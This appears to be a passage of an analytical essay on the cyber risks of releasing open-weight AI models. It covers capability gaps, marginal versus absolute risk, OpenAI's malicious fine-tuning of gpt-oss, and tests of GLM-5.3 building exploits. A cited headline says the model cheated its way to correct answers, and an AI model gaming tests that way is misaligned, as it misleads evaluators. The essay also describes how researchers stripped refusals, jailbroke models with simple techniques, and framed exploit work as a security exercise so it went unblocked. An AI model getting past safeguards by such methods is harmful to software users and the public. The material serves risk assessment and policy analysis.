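Some of the disagreement comes from sudden jumps at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. An open model that beats February's closed models but not April's counts as having reached February's level. Its successor could be much better but still short of April's level, and its measured gap would be longer because more time has passed since February. This may be why Epoch AI found a longer gap for GLM-5.3 than the government testers found for GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 is clearly the better hacker. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict how soon an open model would match the April jump.

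The measured gap also depends on the test. On a set of high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%, so that test shows no gap. On CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, based on standard public tests. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

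Edwards and Emberson estimate the gap at four months, slightly longer than the three months that Epoch AI reported in October 2025. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a general score of 151.6, with a likely range of 148 to 159. It gives GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, a score of 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166. Because scores can have ranges that overlap this much, a one-month difference is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

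General ability can also be a poor guide to dangerous ability. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivaled the best American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the model was far behind on the government hacking tests, which fits Amodei's estimate reasonably well.

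These gaps also don't measure what an attacker can get. The American institute tested the leading closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Criminals don't normally have access to that version, so an open model that is six months behind may be the best one they can use without restriction.

### What defenders can do with the time

A few months may be long enough to fix a lot of software. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should focus on using that time well instead of trying to keep dangerous AI scarce forever.

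Her reason is close to Pilz and colleagues' access effect. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but if it is worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough. Controls would become more invasive and less effective over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar point, adding that limiting access also blocks beneficial uses.

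The value of the buffer depends on how quickly defenders work. If they need D months to prepare for a capability and the open-closed gap is G months, they are exposed for

max(0, D − G)

months. Suppose hospitals need nine months to replace vulnerable systems. With a gap of six months, attackers have an open model for three months before the hospitals are ready. With a gap of four months, they have it for five. Shortening the gap by a third makes the exposure two-thirds longer.

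Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, which raises G. Z.AI's plan to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks would have raised it by half a month. Researchers can also get better at predicting capabilities, so that defenders start before the first model that has them appears. With two months' warning, the hospitals in the example would be exposed for three months even if the gap were only four months.

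The formula assumes that defenders start as soon as the capability exists. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer may not notice what its model can do. Every month it doesn't notice adds a month of exposure. Defenders may also need the closed model to find their own weaknesses, and not all of them can get it.

D, the time defenders need, varies widely. A browser maker that can update every user within weeks might be safe with a gap of either four or six months. A country that needed five years to build up vaccines and disease monitoring would be exposed for 56 months with a four-month gap and 54 with a six-month gap, so a slightly later release would hardly help. Toner accepts that some buffers will be too short, for example if new techniques suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or if several threats arrive together. She also limits her argument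 to people misusing AI, and is less hopeful that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### How much of the spread comes from releases

Measuring the effect of a release requires comparing when each group gets a capability with when it would have got it without the release. The open-closed gap alone doesn't show this difference. If Z.AI had never released GLM-5.2's weights, it would still have finished the model in June 2026 and could still have sold access to it, but other people could not have modified the model or run it without Z.AI's filters.

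A ban on open releases would probably delay a large AI company or a powerful government by months at most. Either could still distill a closed model, reproduce the methods or steal the weights. Losing the chance to study rivals' published models might slow it down a little.

Releases matter much more for a group with $1 million. On the rough figures above, the group would wait about three and a half years before it could afford to train the equivalent of a $100 million model, and somebody with $10,000 would wait about seven. With open releases, both can download something comparable in around half a year, although running it still costs money. So a release might give the group the capability three years sooner, and the person with $10,000 more than six years sooner.

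Those waits could be shorter, because each year more companies would have such a model, and any of them might leak it or sell access carelessly. They could also be longer if companies kept their methods secret. They apply only if nearly all developers hold back their models. When several companies are about to publish similar models, the marginal risk of one more release is much lower.

The second premise is therefore right about the next few years but wrong about the long run. Open releases are the main reason ordinary criminals and hospitals can have their own near-frontier models within months. But even if no company ever published a model, training would eventually become cheap enough for the same people to build any given capability themselves, unless someone also controlled the chips. Keeping weights private would therefore not contain a capability permanently. Open releases would still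 take away most of the time from an authority that wanted only three or four years to strengthen hospitals and power grids.

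## Marginal risk: judging a release against what already exists

If a library book explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium as well as a chatbot does, someone who wants to do harm gains little from the chatbot. The best reply to the second premise, that a release spreads capability which would otherwise have stayed contained, uses the same reasoning. It holds that a release matters only for what it adds to the models and other technologies people already have, which is called its marginal risk.

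Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. They ask how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. Most of the 25 authors work at universities, but some work at Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, which publish, host or promote open models.

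### Six steps, applied to hacking

The method has six steps. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied it to threats including attackers using AI to find flaws in software.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments, and they would use a model to search programs for flaws they could exploit.

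2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.

3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models. Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw is not enough to get in. They run the same search tools as attackers and fix what they find, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.

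4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Criminals advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether they used open models. A closed model's provider can watch for misuse, but it can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a company checking its own software.

5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Researchers had used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

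6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and pay for using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the offense-defense balance.

The analysis found that open models added little risk of this kind, but the same steps gave a different answer for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skill can then use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading.

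Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered at least one step. One of the six showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that information was also on the internet. Because of these gaps, the studies don't establish on their own that open models add risk, though their findings may still be correct.

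The answer about hacking is out of date. By 2026 an open model, Kimi K3, could sometimes complete an entire attack on a simulated company network. Anyone repeating the analysis today would have to revise the fourth step and reconsider the assumptions in the sixth. The method allows for this because it measures risk at a particular time, which also makes a low result in one year a poor reason to approve a release two years later.

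The method's creators acknowledge that it also provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and that it covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### How the US government used the idea in 2024

A 2023 executive order told the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report and published it in July 2024. Most of the public comments NTIA received supported a focus on marginal risk, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub and several civil society groups.

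NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. Open weights had to make the risk greater than it would be with closed models. The risk also had to exceed that from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models. Finally, it had to come from future releases and go beyond what people could already do with published weights. NTIA included this last condition because restrictions work best on unreleased models.

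The purpose of assessing marginal risk was to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with similar risks and benefits. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

The agency then found that it had too little evidence to apply its own test. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, which provides little evidence of what the next one will add. According to the report text quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect forecasts of models' future capabilities.

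NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, while keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later. According to FedScoop, collecting evidence might include compulsory audits and disclosures, and acting might include limits on access.

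This was a reasonable response to weak evidence about the models of 2024, but NTIA itself pointed out that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the developer had released it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can avoid some of this problem by measuring what a model would add before publishing it. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. OpenAI instead estimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker removed its refusals and trained it further.

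OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget. This attacker could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not build a model as good from scratch.

OpenAI then trained the larger gpt-oss model further, as an attacker might, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. Some of this training rewarded the model for answering requests it would normally refuse, until it refused almost none. The rest gave it practice in biology, where it could search the web, and in cybersecurity, where it worked on exercises from hacking competitions. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself, but it left this out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level. OpenAI did not release the retrained models.

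For biology, OpenAI compared the results with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. These represented what an attacker could already download. It also compared them with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of danger, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A model weaker than o3 would presumably fall below it too.

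The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the best of the open models, though it only matched Kimi K2 on one test, and on another its lead over all three rivals was within the margin of error. It led clearly on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, which used procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that were not available online.

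SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so this comparison was out of date before OpenAI published it.

The hacking practice made little difference. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most of the model's failures had general causes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

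An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. Hundreds of attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an attacker making them on a live network would risk being noticed.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

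The study supports that conclusion fairly well for biology, although how much the release added is uncertain. OpenAI retrained its own model but not its rivals', so some of gpt-oss's lead may have come from the extra training. If the same training would have improved DeepSeek's model just as much, the release added less than the tests suggest. But OpenAI used fairly small sets of specialist data and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

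OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's. The results suggest that gpt-oss was not very dangerous, but they don't show whether it was better at hacking than the open models attackers already had.

Comparisons with closed models also need care. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. An equally capable open model would not have extended what AI could do, but it would have given everyone that capability without the provider's safeguards.

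### How small additions accumulate

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to dangerous levels even if no single release causes a clear jump. They advise developers to consider absolute risk (the total level) as well as marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues also object that small increases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and a developer may publish a model if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth. If every release uses its full allowance, the yearly risk after n releases is

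Rₙ = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

The first release raises the annual risk from 1% to 1.1%. After twelve releases it is about 3.1%, although every one of them passed the test. The chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 10% at 1% a year and about 27% at 3.1% a year.

The allowance also grows with each release, because it is a tenth of a larger risk. The first release may add 0.1 percentage points, but the twelfth may add almost 0.29. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add only 0.1 points, the yearly risk would grow more slowly, but twelve releases would still more than double it, to 2.2%.

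The baseline keeps rising because each release becomes part of it. A model that would have looked alarming beside the open models of 2024 can look ordinary beside one released last month. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that developers should not justify open releases by comparing them with earlier ones, and calls the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

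NTIA's third condition counts only the risk that future models add beyond the risk from weights that are already public. This is a sensible way to judge what a ban could still prevent, but it doesn't show how much total risk the public now faces or whether the government should have acted earlier.

The arithmetic depends on each model being more dangerous than the last. If all twelve models were equally capable, those after the first would add little risk, since an attacker needs only one. But developers have released steadily more capable open models, so the assumption is realistic even if the 1% and the one-tenth allowance are invented.

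This weakens marginal risk as a reply to the second premise. A series of releases can give nearly everyone access to dangerous capabilities even if each release adds little. A central authority could therefore lose its chance to contain those capabilities even if every released model passed the marginal risk test.

### Which world to compare with

The result also depends on what would happen if the developer withheld the model. For example, the model might be able to help a small criminal group break into hospital networks when no open model can.

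Compared with today's open models, the release adds the whole capability. But if a rival is going to publish a similar model in four months, the group could get the capability then anyway, so the release adds four months of danger. If every developer kept such models private, the group might have to wait years until it could afford to train one, and the release would add those years of danger.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that it is often unclear which baseline a company should use. The baseline could be the world with or without current AI systems, and those systems might include the company's own or only its competitors'. Counting models that competitors are expected to release is especially risky, since each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two developers could each cite the other's plans and both publish a model that neither would have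 published alone.

The right comparison seems to depend on who is deciding. A hospital's security team needs to compare the new model with the tools attackers already have, to see what has changed. A single company can't stop its rivals from publishing models, so it may reasonably consider what they are likely to do. But it should have good evidence that they will publish, and an announcement is weak evidence when plans often change.

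A government that can restrict all the developers in its country should compare a release with a world in which they all hold back, rather than take their plans as given, because it has the power to change those plans. It would still have to allow for releases from other countries.

### What speaks for the test

The benefits of open releases also accumulate, because each new open model gives people something better to adapt, and some of them use it to protect computer systems. Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues for open frontier models in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks counted more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

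A risk estimate that counts every new danger but leaves out every new defense will always rise. In the example above, suppose that each release also led to defensive work that cut the yearly risk by a tenth before the next one arrived. Each round would multiply the risk by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so after twelve rounds it would be about 0.89%, slightly lower than at the start.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models materially raised catastrophic risk. He thinks restrictions should require strong evidence of harm, because people who can't use open models must depend on a few companies. He also points out that others besides developers can reduce risk, since banks can block payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

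Brooks's general point about other defenses still holds, but his reading of the evidence predates the hacking abilities of the open models released in 2026. Waiting for confident evidence also raises the problem NTIA identified, that the evidence may come too late. Brooks partly answers this by accepting that governments could, if necessary, require outside testing before a frontier release, along with a documented decision that considers foreseeable risks.

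Another reply is that a test based only on absolute risk would penalize one developer for what others had done. Suppose a government will not accept a yearly risk above 1.5%. The first four releases in the example bring the risk to about 1.46%, so all are legal. The fifth would take it to 1.61%, so the government refuses it, although it would raise the risk by a tenth, just as each of the others did. The refusal also doesn't reduce the risk from the first four.

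That is unfair to the fifth developer, but it may still be the right decision. A city that limits total air pollution can refuse a permit to a new factory even though older factories caused most of the problem. The limit protects the people who breathe the air, and the latest factory's small contribution doesn't make them any safer. The city can also make the older factories cut their emissions, but nobody can do the equivalent with weights that are already public.

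Marginal risk shows how much risk refusing a particular release would prevent, while absolute risk shows how urgently society needs to prevent any further risk. If the total risk is high but a new model adds nothing to it, refusing the release would deprive people of the model's benefits without making them safer, and spending money on defenses would probably help more.

### Marginal risk in the frameworks of 2026

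According to Bengio and colleagues, some AI companies now use marginal risk in their safety policies, defining the risk they will tolerate by how much a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. They found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to count a small increase in risk relative to competitors as a reason to deploy a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for this. It also scored every company below 25% for defining acceptable risk in a way outsiders could verify.

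Judging a release by its marginal risk differs from normal practice in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes established risk management as first deciding how much risk is acceptable and then analyzing the product. If a company instead measures itself against competitors, its limit on acceptable risk rises whenever one of them releases a more dangerous model.

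In a framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues apply this idea to open weights. They base how much checking a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterward. One that matches them should go through standardized tests. One that is well below them needs only simpler evaluation and oversight by the developer and its community.

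The framework combines this with limits that don't depend on competitors. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from versions deliberately made more dangerous. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers. If a model crosses a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome, such as certain biological threats, the developer should suspend the release.

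Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. That threshold depends on society's defenses too. The same model might be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't.

The red lines matter because the frontier moves. A model as capable as the best closed model of 2025 would now be well below the frontier, so the sliding scale alone would require only light checks, even though the model could help an attacker as much as before.

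Tse and colleagues recognize that risk can build up across releases and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change. A developer can do this for its own models, but the total risk also depends on what every other company has published. Somebody would have to track the risk across all companies and have the power to act on it.

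## GLM-5.3 and whether attackers or defenders gain more

A series of open-weight releases makes the world more dangerous only if attackers gain more from the models than defenders do. There is now some evidence about this for hacking. In August 2026, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can turn flaws in real software into working attacks. By early December, researchers had tested the model in several ways, and the public had been able to use it for about three months. Two older papers help explain what to look for in the results.

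### When publication helps defenders

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the software's maker time to fix it. The critics reasoned that attackers would get the knowledge anyway and that defenders need it to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this reasoning also works for AI research.

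Publishing a discovery does little for attackers who would have made it alone or who lack the skill to apply it. It helps those in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Publishing a trained model's weights adds to this group people who could use the model but could never have paid to train it.

How much defenders gain depends on whether a good fix exists, how many people will look for it, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Software does well on these measures because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and many computers install updates automatically.

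Publishing a weakness helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that hotels and apartment buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbor build a better bunker.

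Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would often harm security more than help it, and that this would happen more often than with publishing software flaws. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't simply stop trusting voices they know.

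That reason is weaker for a model that attacks software, where openness has its best record. But that record comes from publishing individual flaws, which shows defenders exactly what to fix. GLM-5.3 gives people a tool for finding flaws, and defenders have to run it on their own systems before they learn anything from it.

### When both sides get better tools

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict. One of its models covers zero-days, which are software flaws known to attackers but not to the software's makers.

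Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and defenders separately find D of them and fix those. Until one side has found them all, the number the attacker can expect to use is

S = A × (1 − D/N)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 20, defenders will probably have fixed about four of the attacker's 20, which leaves 16. If each side finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. If each finds 80, the attacker is left with 16 again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

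Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies attacking along a border, and they identified four conditions that together produce it:

1. An attack fails at any point that the defender has fully covered.
2. With enough resources, the defender can cover every point.
3. With fewer resources, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds somewhere.

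Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because if a ship fired enough interceptors to cover every approach, they would hit each other. In that case, more missiles on both sides help the attacker.

The software model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search, which is unrealistic and makes the defender's position look better than it is. It also assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might change this, since two people running similar tools would tend to find the same flaws, and that would help defenders. For this reason they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. An open release should increase the overlap, because defenders can run the same model as attackers.

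The formula also suggests that a release affects some defenders differently from others. Suppose a large company uses a closed model to find 60 of its 100 flaws, while attackers find 20 with older tools and can use about eight of theirs. If an open model lets the attackers find 60, they can use 24, and the company gains nothing from the release.

A volunteer project with no such model might find and fix only 10 of its 100 flaws, so attackers who find 20 would still have 18 they could use. If an open model lets both sides find 60, attackers would have 24, and the project would be worse off. If it lets both sides find 90, attackers would have nine, and the project would be safer than before. Whether an open model helps or hurts such a project could therefore depend on how good the model is at finding flaws.

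### The head start from Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The company withheld it from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

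In the formula, a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it, but in practice somebody first has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. The figure of 10,000 counts the flaws that defenders found, whether or not they had been fixed, so attackers may still have been able to use many of them when GLM-5.3 was released.

Automated searches produce many false leads, so checking the results takes a lot of work. A technical blog post, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives an example from the paper that introduced CyberGym, a test of how well models find flaws. Models caused 759 crashes in real software, and people examined them by hand and confirmed nine zero-days.

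Some security researchers thought Mythos was getting too much attention. After Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, joshuasaxe181906 argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most criminal groups. They have to break into a network, stay there, spread through it and turn the access into money. A capable agent could help with many of these tasks, and no provider monitors a group that runs one on its own hardware. On this view, an open model can help criminals more than a better closed one that they can't use freely.

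### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, then published them under the permissive MIT license. Axios reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym in the company's own tests, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues report that the center found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

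Anthropic's own assessment followed on September 29. Its researchers found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. Abdullahi (2026) covered the assessment under the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

Fasano and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's refusals. Simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that the model can also help defenders.

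Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but other testers also found that GLM-5.3 rarely refused. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks and it refused none of them. Refusals matter less in an open model than in a closed one, since anyone with the weights can train them away. Better safeguards would therefore mostly have stopped casual users and people who use the model through someone else's service.

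Irregular's scenarios draw on real incidents. A model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on each other, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading closed models. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released about eight months before GLM-5.3.

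In a separate test, the firm added flaws to open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model's memory of the original code helped it notice what had changed. Closed models do this too. Such memory doesn't help an attacker find new flaws in unfamiliar software, so tests of this kind may make models look better at finding flaws than they are.

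### Six Firefox releases and one failure on Chrome

In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a problem the model could not have memorized. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which used six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26.

Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker who studies a fix during this delay, called the patch gap, can learn about a flaw that users' browsers still have. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed frontier model, so few attackers could do it.

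Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version, they gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information available on the release date. It produced a working attack on all six, once in 12 hours. Anyone who visited a web page containing the attack could have had files stolen without clicking on anything. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.AI nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

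Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including building a realistic test environment, which is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group would probably have to do some of the same preparation, but it could reuse that work for each new version.

Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on those too. Well-protected software may still be beyond a model like GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence of this, because better instructions or a better model might succeed. Based on early test scores, they thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger at this work. Moonshot AI published that model's weights in November, but said it had reduced the model's hacking skills first.

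The experiment shows a weakness in the formula, which treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. During the patch gap, attackers can use the defenders' fix to locate the flaw, so when defenders fix many flaws, attackers also have more to study. Chmura had predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws in software that people had not yet updated.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

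### The flaws of October

In late October, so many critical flaws came to light in widely used software that some people called it "Black October". They included PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP, and at least one in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in known flaws, which he expects to take a long time to level off. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working.

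There is little evidence that attackers exploited many of these flaws. Lambert noted more reports of hacks, including a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he didn't consider the cryptocurrency industry a good guide because it has a very long history of hacks. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

That is one observer's impression after a few weeks of news, and victims may later discover break-ins that have already happened. A rise in disclosed flaws isn't bad in itself, because it can mean that defenders are searching harder, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders fix.

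The disclosures also don't show which models attackers were using. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. That isn't clear evidence that the hackers used an open-weight model, because open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

Hugging Face provides a clearer example on the defenders' side. When it investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the guardrails on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. An investigator has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and a company with its own copy of a model doesn't have to convince a provider that its reasons are good.

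Z.AI also offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. By its own count, its models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. As with Glasswing, finding flaws does not protect anyone until somebody fixes them.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert, who has helped to build open models, argued that the danger was exaggerated. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that existing trends would have sped up, with more security incidents. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached about Mythos's level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign that much had changed.

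Lambert was answering alarming predictions. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had predicted "chaos", because attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Lambert considered Mowshowitz's prediction more reasonable than the others.

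On October 30, Lambert largely stood by his claim but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He also wrote that he should have explained what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expects that the industry will have to spend heavily to change how it works with software.

The first months after GLM-5.3's release count against the most extreme predictions, but they are weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been accidentally released in April. GLM-5.3 arrived more than four months after Mythos Preview, and by then selected defenders had already searched critical software for vulnerabilities with a comparable model. An accidental release in April would have given attackers Mythos Preview before that search began.

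How much this matters depends on how many of the important flaws defenders had fixed by August. If they had fixed most of them, the lack of a disaster in September was partly the result of Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, and Lambert can't use it to argue that withholding was unnecessary. If they had fixed only a small share, attackers in August faced much the same software as in April, and the lack of a disaster supports his argument better.

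Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal still has to get people to visit the malicious page. This is reassuring if models can do only one step, but less so if joshuasaxe181906 is right that agents can help with the others. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which suggests that it can sometimes connect the steps, but not reliably. If later open models complete most of those scenarios, the steps other than finding a flaw will hold criminals back much less.

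### The balance at technological maturity

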